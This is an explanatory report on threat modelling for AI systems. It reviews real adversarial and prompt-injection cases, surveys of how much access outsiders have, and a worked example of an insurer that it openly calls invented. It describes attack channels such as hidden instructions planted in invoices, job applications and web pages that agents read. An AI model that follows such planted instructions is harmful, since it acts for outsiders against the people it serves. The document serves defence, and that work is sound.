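Raff and colleagues reviewed eight attacks that their sources presented as real or practical, most of them from ATLAS. They asked, among other things, whether the attacker had an easier alternative, whether the attack would achieve a realistic goal and whether it had happened outside research.

| Attack | Objections raised by Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Disguising malware with text from approved programs | Third party disclosed it to the maker, with no confirmed criminal use |
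| Copying a translation service | Academic setting, no malice, no plausible motive |
| Obtaining a face-recognition firm's exposed data and code | Third party disclosed it, with no confirmed criminal use |
| Wearing a printed patch on a hat to avoid recognition | Academic setting, easier alternative, no plausible motive |
| Copying a spam filter to evade it | Third party disclosed it, no plausible motive |
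| Feeding false videos to the tax office's face check | Ordinary security measures would have largely prevented it |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None |
| Playing a sound that fools a voice check | Academic setting, no plausible motive, ordinary measures would have helped |

Four of the eight attacks lacked a plausible motive. The hat is the clearest example among the image attacks, because a person trying to avoid recognition would be wearing a conspicuous sticker that would make any guard suspicious. The tax fraud was the only case in which criminals altered a camera system's input for gain. Raff and colleagues suggest a remedy that has little to do with the model, which is to register people in person and give each one a cryptographic key.

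The review leaves out some relevant cases because it excluded ATLAS entries in which people relied on human effort alone. That rule would exclude an attack by a man wearing a wig. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence suggests that low-tech attacks are the usual kind, so a review that omits them will make real attacks on AI look rarer than they are.

The attackers' motives are different in the newer cases. The operators of the false documentation site wanted $3 per agent, the sender of the invoice email a wire transfer, and the job applicant an interview. None of them needed access to a model's internals, and adding a hidden sentence takes so little effort that even a small chance of success may justify it. The newer cases support Raff and colleagues on remedies. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before the assistant reads a message and requiring human approval for payments and changes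 to suppliers' details, both of which work without a more robust model.

### Attacks that leave no record

An attack that fully succeeds can look like ordinary business. After the false video passed the tax office's check, the system presumably recorded a normal verification of a real taxpayer, but investigators could still follow the invoices. A job applicant who gets an interview through hidden text leaves no such trail unless somebody inspects the file. A seller whose altered photograph attracts a few extra purchases may leave no trail at all.

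The missing number of attempts is a practical problem for anyone who has to decide on a defence. Raff and colleagues show why with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model. If every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs, and all errors cost the same, the switch reduces errors only when

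z < A p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. This figure leaves out the cost of training the robust model. In fraud, an attack may also cost far more than an ordinary mistake, which would justify a larger loss of accuracy.

Case reports don't provide enough information to estimate p. The tax case shows that at least one attack succeeded, but the accounts don't include the number of checks the office ran or how many false videos it rejected or accepted. A conviction rate can't be used instead because it depends on which cases prosecutors pursue. The Hongkou office took on 50 cases of misused personal information from 2019 onwards, a total that includes people who only sold data.

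Nobody monitors some channels for attacks. Email companies scan email and Common Crawl stores web pages, so attacks there may be counted. But if somebody shines a torch at a car's camera, the car may record only a few bright frames that look much like low sun. If a planted note makes a warehouse robot put an item in the wrong basket, the note may be gone by the time anyone checks, and a supervisor will probably blame the robot. So a lack of reported attacks using lighting or notes is weak evidence that people don't try them, and the owner has to judge the risk by who can get near the camera.

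## Surveys of the access organisations give outsiders

Case reports cover only people who attacked a system and left some trace. Surveys of the people who run AI systems can help identify others who could attack, because an owner may know who has access even if nobody has misused it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about such access for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023).

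### The respondents and the questions

The researchers recruited respondents from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for AI engineers, and did not pay them. They didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with a service such as ChatGPT. About half of the respondents (51.7%) had models in production, and 77.1% worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

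The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Respondents with several projects chose one to answer about. They stated whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use and its outputs. They also estimated how many outputs an outsider could see and how many queries an outsider could make.

Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question. Grosse and colleagues kept the 70 incomplete replies and mostly give results as shares of all 271, so missing answers lower the percentages. The percentages are higher among the 203 people who answered all four questions about access.

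| What any outsider can do | Share of all 271 | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% | 43.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| Submit inputs without seeing outputs | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Some other combination | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Unknown, answers missing | 25.1% | – |

The researchers then compared these answers with the access that published attacks assume. White-box attacks with adversarial examples need both the model and a way to submit inputs, and outsiders had both in 4.1% of cases. Black-box attacks don't need the model, and the conditions for them held in 34.6%.

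The 4.1% probably understates what attackers can know. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and develop attacks on it, as Lu and colleagues did when they designed their robot patches using a published visual encoder.

The 34.6% figure also understates the access some actors have, because Grosse and colleagues group clients with employees and use "third party" to mean anyone at all. A bank that checks customers' faces on their own phones could truthfully answer that it controls access, even though every customer can submit a video.

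These percentages are all approximate. One passage of the paper gives the share of systems that outsiders can query as 39.5%, but the detailed answers about query limits add up to 44.4%, and those about access patterns add up to at least 46.4%.

### Almost no attempts, or no limit

Respondents also estimated the total number of queries an outsider could make while the model was available. The researchers compared these estimates with the number of queries that published attacks had needed, using counts from earlier reviews. The last column covers model stealing, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to build a copy, on which they can practise attacks in private.

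| Queries allowed | Respondents | Black-box attack papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most organisations allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. The attacks in eight of the 11 black-box papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

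An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 would fit within the limits of only about 29%. To reach many more systems, an attacker needs a method that works within a handful of tries.

The "none" row probably includes some systems that allow a few queries, because the lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10". Elsewhere, the paper reports that at least 26.3% of respondents allow fewer than 10 queries, which is more than the entire "fewer than 100" row. A passport gate that gives each traveller three tries would therefore seem to belong under "none".

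The owner of a system with no query limit can usually add one, but Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on such limits in a security assessment because the settings can change. A limit also has to cover all of an attacker's accounts, since one person may open several.

### Attackers who never see the answer

In the 7.4% of cases where outsiders can submit inputs but see no outputs, an attacker can't use the system's responses to refine an image. Many of the people who could alter an image input are in this position. A job applicant may hear nothing for weeks and then receive a rejection with many possible causes. Someone who leaves a note in a warehouse may never find out whether a robot read it.

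Attackers who can submit inputs but can't see the outputs have to rely on transfer. Grosse and colleagues ask for more research on transfer, including cases where the attacker doesn't know what data the target was trained on. They describe submitting inputs without seeing outputs as the most practical setting according to their respondents. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, since more than four times as many respondents let outsiders see the outputs too. More research on transfer still makes sense for images, because someone who can alter a scene often has no account on the system that photographs it.

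How much an attacker loses by not knowing the target system depends on the method. Computed patterns seldom transferred to real cars or commercial models, but Chen and colleagues' written instructions transferred more often. For a supplier who can practise on a public chatbot, the table should list the number of invoices they can send under "attempts" and the chatbot under "knowledge".

### Few respondents can have worked with photographs

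Just over half of the respondents said their model took between 10 and 1,000 input values. A colour picture with 1,000 values is about 18 pixels square, which is too small to show a readable road sign or invoice. Some respondents may have counted measurements computed from an image instead of its pixels, but most of these systems probably take data more like a row in a spreadsheet. The percentages therefore can't be used as rates for systems that take images.

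Outsiders may also be able to alter a model's input without having access to its interface. A carmaker could correctly report that no outsider can query its sign detector, although anyone can alter a road sign with a sticker. A company may restrict an assistant to its own staff but let it open any web page, including pages outsiders control. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater.

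They estimate a margin of error of about 6%. That calculation assumes a random sample, which personal contacts and online groups don't provide.

They also looked for characteristics that predict how much access an organisation gives. Neither company size nor the respondent's knowledge of AI security had a statistically significant relationship with access to the model or the number of queries. Because they made 56 comparisons, they set a strict threshold for significance and could have missed weak relationships. Still, an owner's expertise is not a reason to skip asking who can send the system an image.

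### Agents that read what outsiders write

By 2025, researchers could survey people who were running agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and focuses on 86 systems in production or pilot use. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 14 of which used ready-made models without further training, so the 2023 survey might well have excluded the developers on those 14 teams.

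The main users were employees for 52% of the agents, outside customers for 40% and other software for the rest. The 40% is not directly comparable with the 34.6% from 2023, because Pan and colleagues counted customers as outsiders, whereas the earlier survey grouped them with employees.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that even an agent used only by employees can take in emails, web pages or database records from strangers, which is all the access an attacker needs to inject instructions.

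Pan and colleagues asked respondents what data their agents take in. Databases were the most common source, at 89.7%, followed by live user input at 65.5% and retrieved public data at 34.5%. At most 29 people answered, so the last figure represents about ten systems. A database may hold invoices or application forms from outside, but the categories don't separate these from a company's own records. The share of agents that a supplier or the owner of a web page could reach is still unknown.

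Text was accepted by 93% of the agents. Far fewer accepted images, though images were among the additions that teams most often planned. In late 2025, an attacker could therefore target fewer agents with a doctored picture than with text. The gap may have narrowed as teams carried out their plans.

The interviews suggest that organisations restrict what an agent can do more than what it can read. Six of the 20 teams let their agents read data but not change it. In the wider survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These restrictions limit the damage an injected instruction can do, but they don't change the sender's access.

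### Owners who haven't noticed a channel

Survey respondents won't report a customer's attachment as a way into their system if they have never thought of it as one. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small company whose system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The researchers analysed the system with three published methods for finding threats in AI software. One method missed prompt injection, while the other two identified it in every AI-assisted process examined. None of the three revealed the risk of giving the model too much freedom to act.

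Seven of the company's developers then read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team alone wouldn't have caught the risk of data leaking through cloud services. These developers all worked for a single company, and they judged a report on the methods without trying them. Still, their responses show how a team can build a system around outsiders' documents and overlook how those documents could affect it.

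Earlier researchers also found gaps in awareness. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) drew on 2019 interviews about how practitioners understood attacks on machine learning. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and how much these worried them. Respondents who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently.

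Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about image models in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks, only four saw possible security problems in convolutional networks, a type long used for images. The survey had just 12 respondents, some recruited at a conference in 2023, so it can't establish how common that view is today.

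### Security teams report incidents, not access

Surveys of security staff have more respondents but ask a different question. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This figure can include both attacks by users who type something malicious into a chatbot and attacks by strangers who hide instructions in documents.

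In the same survey, 62% reported an attack using deepfakes (faked audio, pictures or video). The question combined attempts to trick employees with attempts to exploit automated processes, so the figure can't be used as a rate of fraud against face checks. According to Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 43% had experienced deepfakes in audio calls and 37% in video calls, and the target in both is usually a person.

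Estimates of security incidents involving agents vary widely. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 47% of respondents had experienced one in the past year. The figure was 65% in another Cloud Security Alliance survey released five days later. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports a figure of one in five for agent-related breaches, mainly from prompt injection and data exposure. An incident can be much less serious than a breach, which may explain part of the difference. Security companies commissioned or ran all three surveys and benefit if customers worry about agents. None of the figures separates images from text.

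In the second Alliance survey, which had 418 respondents, 82% of organisations had found agents they hadn't known were running, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. An organisation can't list who can send images to an agent if it doesn't know the agent exists.

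## Drawing up the map: a worked example

The motor insurer in this example and all the figures about it are invented. It handles 20,000 repair claims a year, about 80 every working day, and wants to pay the small ones without sending an assessor. The damaged car goes to an inspection bay, where cameras photograph it under bright lamps and a vision-language model lists the damage. One of the 200 garages that work with the insurer emails a repair estimate, which a second model reads. An agent then looks up the price of each part on shopping websites.

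Ordinary software compares the results. It pays the garage straight away if the total is below £3,000, the bay model found all the damage listed in the estimate, and no part costs over 10% more than its online price. All other claims go to a human assessor.

### Everyone who can alter an input

The first step is to draw the system. The *AI Security Overview* in the AI Exchange, a free guide from the non-profit OWASP, advises drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions, listing the components at each step and assigning each an owner or supplier. For images, the drawing has to start before the camera, with the lamps and the car. Other people can often alter a component too, so the insurer needs to list them as well as the owners and suppliers. It can find many of them in its cleaning and maintenance contracts, its list of keyholders and the accounts on its network.

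- Lighting: the bay employees, the electrician who replaces the lamps, the landlord, and a customer who leaves the headlights on.
- Camera and feed: the cleaner who wipes the lenses, the contractor who services the cameras, the manufacturer that sends software updates, and the network administrators.
- Object in view: the customer, any garage that has the car before the inspection, the employee who parks it, and whoever hangs notices on the wall behind it.
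- Arriving document: the garage, the company whose software prints its estimates, and anyone who breaks into its email.
- Web page: the shop's owner, marketplace sellers, advertisers and people who write reviews.

### From names to rows

The analyst assigns a class of reach by asking whether the actor chooses the starting point and what the finished input must look like. The electrician and the cleaner take whatever car comes in and change how it looks, so their changes preserve the content. A customer can choose which damage to present, but an employee sees the car, so the input must be non-suspicious.

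Nobody at the insurer reads an estimate below £3,000 before the software pays it, so the garage's file only has to contain the right content, such as the car's registration number and a list of parts. The camera contractor's picture has to show the right number plate to pass the software's check, so the contractor's reach is content-constrained too.

The table below covers the main actors. The last column gives the kind of evidence that such a change could mislead a system.

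| Actor | Channel | Reach | Attempts | Knowledge | Who would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Object in view | Non-suspicious: any damage the car could plausibly have | About one claim a year | None needed | Bay employee | Cases in other settings |
| Garage | Object in view | Non-suspicious: can alter a car it tows in | Up to 100 cars a year | None needed | Customer, bay employee | Cases in other settings |
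| Garage | Arriving document | Content-constrained: any estimate for the right car | 100 estimates a year | Can practise on public models | Nobody below £3,000 | Experiments on commercial models, cases |
| Garage that owns a parts shop | Web page | Content-constrained: the whole page, if it gives a price | Every lookup on its site | Can practise on public models | Shoppers | Measurements of live pages, cases |
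| Bay employee | Lighting | Content-preserving: can dim or move lamps | Every car on a shift | Sees the bay model's output | Colleagues | Experiments |
| Bay employee | Object in view | Content-constrained: any car with the right number plate | Every car on a shift | Sees the bay model's output | Colleagues, customer if present | Cases in other settings |
| Cleaner | Camera and feed | Content-preserving: the same blur in every picture | 80 cars a day until someone cleans the lens | None needed | Anyone who checks the pictures | Experiment |
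| Electrician | Lighting | Content-preserving: brightness and colour | 80 cars a day until someone changes the lamps | None needed | Bay employees | Experiments |
| Camera contractor | Camera and feed | Content-constrained: any picture with the right number plate | Every picture | Knows the equipment | Nobody below £3,000 | Case, experiment |
| Marketplace seller | Web page | Non-suspicious: own picture and description | Every lookup that shows the listing | Doesn't know the model | Shoppers, marketplace staff | Experiments on open models |
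| Advertiser | Web page | Non-suspicious: the space they have bought | Every visit that shows the advert | Doesn't know the model | Shoppers | Experiments on open models |

None of these people needs to make their changes too small to see. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports similar experience from examining, with full access, AI products that had millions of users.

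The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. For the contractor, the closest case is the false video at the Shanghai tax office, where the fraudsters controlled the feed from their own device. For the cleaner, the evidence is a single experiment with a sticker on a lens. "Cases in other settings" means deceptions such as the wigs at the identity check, which show that people alter what a camera sees for money but don't involve cars. None of the rows relies on surveys, because the insurer can count its own garages and key-holders instead of estimating how many a typical company has.

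A false estimate affects one claim, a smear on a lens affects 80 a day, and a marketplace listing for a popular bumper may affect every claim that includes that bumper.

### One garage in three rows

The garage has three rows because its reach differs between channels, as do the people who might notice tampering. An altered estimate may go unread, but a customer collecting the car could see a new dent. If the analyst merged the rows, a defence against false estimates might seem to cover everything the garage could do.

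Separate rows also make it easier to spot checks that don't work. The software compares the estimate with the bay's pictures, but if the garage towed the car in, it had a chance to alter both the car and the estimate. The software also compares the garage's prices with prices on the web, but a garage that owns a parts shop can set both if the agent visits the shop's site.

Some weaknesses involve no false image. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In this example, a garage can charge 9% above the web price for every part and pass every check. If the software skips the comparison when the agent finds no price, a page that fails to load is enough to avoid the price check. OWASP describes a similar danger in systems that retrieve documents, where an attacker can deliberately trigger an unsafe fallback.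 The insurer can prevent skipped comparisons by sending any claim without a web price to an assessor.

### When a garage and a bay employee work together

Suppose a car has only a scratched door, and the garage wants the insurer to pay for a new bonnet too. The garage can add a bonnet to the estimate, but the bay's pictures will show an undamaged one. A bay employee could present a different car with a damaged bonnet, but an honest estimate from the garage wouldn't include a new bonnet. If the two cooperate, the pictures will match the estimate.

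Let v be what the bay's pictures would show without interference and d the honest estimate. Write R_G(d) for the estimates the garage can send and R_E(v) for the pictures the employee can bring about. The pairs of inputs that each can produce are then

garage alone: {v} × R_G(d)

employee alone: R_E(v) × {d}

together: R_E(v) × R_G(d)

If the garage has ten possible estimates and the employee ten possible sets of pictures, including the honest one in each case, each alone can produce ten pairs. Both lists include the honest pair, so they contain 19 different pairs. Working together, the garage and the employee can produce 100. The fraud needs one of the other 81 pairs, in which both the pictures and the estimate are false, and an analyst who only added up the rows would miss all of them.

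Nine actors form 36 possible pairs, but most don't matter. For each decision, the analyst can list the inputs that have to agree, then look for the smallest group that controls all of them. A payment for damage that isn't there requires false pictures and a false estimate. The garage could get the pictures from a bay employee or the camera contractor, or it could work with the customer, who might present old damage as new. Overpayment for a part requires a false estimate and a false web price, so a garage without its own online shop would need a seller's help.

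The second person may not know about the fraud. If the electrician's new lamps make old rust look like fresh damage, a garage that notices can exploit this without any agreement between them.

An employee's part in such a fraud may also look like normal work. MITRE CTID, a research centre at the American non-profit MITRE, has published a separate knowledge base of insider techniques and notes that many of them seem harmless in isolation. In the bay, moving a lamp or reparking a car is part of the job, so colleagues are unlikely to report it.

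### Ranking by gain and cost

The insurer can't defend every row equally. Evtimov and colleagues suggest weighing what an attacker stands to gain against the resources the attack takes. OWASP lists seven things that affect how likely an attack is: the attacker's access, motive and budget, the risk of getting caught, the system's susceptibility, the number of potential attackers, and data on past incidents and attempts. Several of these fit into a simple estimate of an attacker's yearly profit:

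net gain = n p g − c − q f

Here n is the number of tries in a year, p is the chance that each try works, g is the gain from each success and c is the cost of preparing. The last term is q, the chance of being caught during the year, times f, the resulting loss. All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Actor | n | p | g | c | q | f | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage with a bay employee's help | 30 | 80% | £1,500 | £10,000 | 25% | £60,000 | £11,000 |
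| Garage, false estimate | 100 | 30% | £200 | £500 | 10% | £20,000 | £3,500 |
| Garage, false estimate and own parts shop | 100 | 70% | £80 | £1,000 | 10% | £20,000 | £2,600 |
| Customer, old damage | 1 | 50% | £600 | £20 | 5% | £2,000 | £180 |
| Marketplace seller | 2,000 | 20% | £0 | £100 | 1% | £1,000 | −£110 |
| Camera contractor | 10 | 90% | £1,500 | £2,000 | 30% | £50,000 | −£3,500 |

The garage that bribes an employee comes first because it can claim for repairs the car never needed, whereas a garage acting alone can only exaggerate real ones. The £10,000 goes to the employee, who must also expect to profit. They do if being caught would cost them £30,000, because a 25% chance of being caught makes their expected loss £7,500.

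The seller has 2,000 chances a year but nothing to gain, because the insurer looks at prices without buying anything. If the agent started ordering parts, g would become the profit on each sale and the seller would move up the ranking.

These figures can change the order. If the chance of catching the garage and the employee were 50% instead of 25%, the garage would lose £4,000 a year and their row would drop from first place to last. If the chance of catching the contractor were 10% instead of 30%, the contractor would make £6,500 and move from last place to second. The insurer probably knows less about q than about any other number in the table, because a successful fraud may leave no record.

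It can get round this by calculating the value of q at which the net gain is zero:

q₀ = (n p g − c) / f

The value of q₀ is about 43% for the garage with an employee's help, 27.5% for the garage with a false estimate, and 23% for the contractor. The insurer may not know whether it would catch a corrupt pair 25% or 35% of the time, but the fraud pays at either rate, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to act.

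The chance of success, p, is also hard to estimate. A laboratory success rate is a poor substitute, because the insurer loses money only if the software pays.

A ranking by the attacker's profit shows who is most tempted, but the insurer may lose more to others. Suppose that one customer in 100 presents old damage, four garages send false estimates and one garage bribes an employee. The insurer then loses £60,000 to the 200 customers, who each gain little, £36,000 to the garage with the employee's help and £24,000 to the other four garages.

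Accidents need a separate list, because a person who makes a mistake gains nothing. If the electrician's lamps cause errors in 5% of inspections and nobody notices for ten working days, 40 of the 800 claims go wrong. At £150 each, the errors cost £6,000, as much as a dishonest garage takes in a year. Photographing the same reference panel every morning would probably reveal the problem on the first day.

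### Taking pictures with the insurer's own device

Garages in this example attach their own photographs to an estimate, so they can alter any pixel. The insurer could lend each garage a camera that signs every picture as it is taken, and reject pictures without a valid signature. To deceive the insurer, a garage would then have to put something false in front of the lens, so its photographs would move from the document row to the object row.

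Evtimov and colleagues think projections and adversarial patches take an attacker much more effort than replacing the picture. The device doesn't protect the written part of the estimate, where the garage can still list false repairs or add instructions for the model.

Signing pictures in the bay camera would also stop the contractor from replacing the feed on the cable, as long as the contractor can't get the signing key from the camera. It wouldn't stop the bay employee, because the camera would sign a picture of the wrong car too.

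### A second source under someone else's control

Extra cameras in the bay wouldn't stop the employee either, because they would all photograph the same substitute car. A second source helps if a different person controls it. The insurer could have an assessor from another office re-inspect 5% of cars, chosen at random after the software has approved the claim but before the repair starts.

If the assessor recognises every false claim, the chance of catching at least one of n false claims with a re-inspection rate s is

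1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 30 false claims and a 5% re-inspection rate, the chance of at least one re-inspection is about 79%, above the 43% at which the fraud stops paying. The garage and the employee could make fewer claims to avoid attention. Five claims would cut the chance to about 23%, but they would also cut the expected takings from £36,000 to £6,000, too little to cover the employee's payment.

The calculation fails if the employee can find out which cars the assessor will see, or helps to choose them. It also assumes the assessor looks at the car itself and not at the bay's pictures.

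A second source helps with web prices too. If the agent checks prices at two shops with different owners and the software uses the lower one, a garage can't raise the limit through its own shop alone. Two listings on the same marketplace may not be enough, because one company can open two seller accounts.

### Limiting attempts

OWASP's *Input threats* gives rough query counts for different attacks. Misleading a model that the attacker knows nothing about typically takes thousands of queries, and an adversarial patch takes tens. An attack that transfers from a similar model needs no queries to the target. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries would take about a week at one a minute. At 100 estimates a year, they would take a century.

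The limit has to count corrected versions. If the software rejects an estimate within seconds, gives the reason and accepts a new one, a garage may get 100 tries in an afternoon. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They recommend that a system stop processing inputs and returning answers after several wrong ones. The insurer could pass an estimate to an assessor after the third rejected version.

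A limit for each garage doesn't stop several garages from sharing what they learn. OWASP suggests a cap on total use across all accounts to counter attacks by groups. Here the cap would have to leave room for a busy week after a hailstorm, so an alert to staff may be more practical than a hard cap.

OWASP also says that limits don't stop attacks that work on the first try. An estimate that a garage has prepared on a public model could be one such attack.

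### Limiting what the system may do unaided

Lowering the automatic payment limit from £3,000 to £1,000 leaves everyone's reach unchanged but reduces what they can gain. The garage with a bay employee's help could then take at most £1,000 per claim without an assessor reviewing it. With the other figures unchanged, the garage would lose at least £1,000 a year. More claims would go to assessors, which costs money, and the same false evidence may persuade an assessor who looks only at the bay's pictures and the estimate.

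When an assessor does open the estimate, the garage's reach in that channel shrinks from content-constrained to non-suspicious.

The insurer might later want to replace its separate programs with one agent that reads estimates, looks up prices and makes payments. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group, argues against such a design. It recommends treating the model itself as a possible attacker, because people who can send it data can often influence what it does. A model that reads untrusted content should have no access to confidential data or to functions that change anything.

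For web prices, this means using a model that can only return a number. Ordinary code then checks that the number is plausible for the part and passes it on, so the program that pays never receives any text from the page. An advertiser who misleads the model can cause a wrong price within the plausible range, but can't make a payment.

### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP leave to the analyst

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. For systems that classify or predict, it lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the data the model receives in use, control of the source code, limits on changing labels, and the ability to query the model.

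Most rows in the insurer's map involve control of the data the model receives in use. The cleaner with a cloth and the contractor working on the cable would therefore get the same entry, and the analyst has to work out how their reach differs. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

The taxonomy covers tampering with training data, which the insurer's map leaves out. If the insurer trains its next model on pictures from the bay, everyone who can alter those pictures can also affect the training data. One false claim might then influence later decisions about other people's cars, so each row of the map would need a second entry for training.

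MITRE ATLAS (2026) sorts attackers' methods into 16 tactics, such as gathering information, gaining access and causing harm. It counts physical access to the place where a system collects its data as a form of access to the model, so it covers the bay. MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats, keeps a copy of one ATLAS entry that mentions laser pointers and light bulbs as tools for disrupting sensors. An analyst can use the catalogue to check a row for missing methods, but still has to find out who has a key to the bay.

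Each technique also has a maturity label, which records how much evidence there is that it works. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the first level, "Feasible", as shown to work in research. The higher levels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity to help set priorities.

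This resembles the evidence column in the insurer's map, but the labels need checking. ATLAS rates deepfake phishing as "Feasible", even though the same entry cites reports of real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. An insurer that hid every "Feasible" technique would miss deepfake phishing. The labels also describe techniques in general, so they can't show whether one would work on this bay's cameras. For ordinary insurance fraud, MITRE has a separate catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework.

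OWASP's AI Exchange has the procedure closest to the one used here. The analyst answers questions such as whether the system takes in untrusted data and whether the model can trigger actions, then considers what an attacker would gain. OWASP's example is a skin diagnosis from a photograph. A patient normally doesn't want a wrong diagnosis, but might if faking a disease could bring compensation from a restaurant. The insurer's customers are in much the same position as that patient.

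The Exchange also covers whether to reduce, transfer (for example to an insurer), avoid or accept each risk. But the answer to the question about untrusted data is "yes" both for an advertiser with one small space and for the owner of the whole page, so the analyst has to add how far each one's reach extends and look for people who could work together.

Other methods begin with what needs protecting. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents a tool that helps users list an AI system's assets, threats and countermeasures and estimate the remaining risk. The insurer is less likely to forget its training data or customers' records if it starts with assets, though starting with people makes it less likely to forget the cleaner.

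OWASP warns that even a small change to a model, prompt, data source or tool can invalidate earlier evidence, and advises retesting afterwards. For a system that takes images, the insurer also has to redraw the map when the people change, even if the software doesn't, such as when a new cleaning company gets the keys or a garage buys a parts shop.
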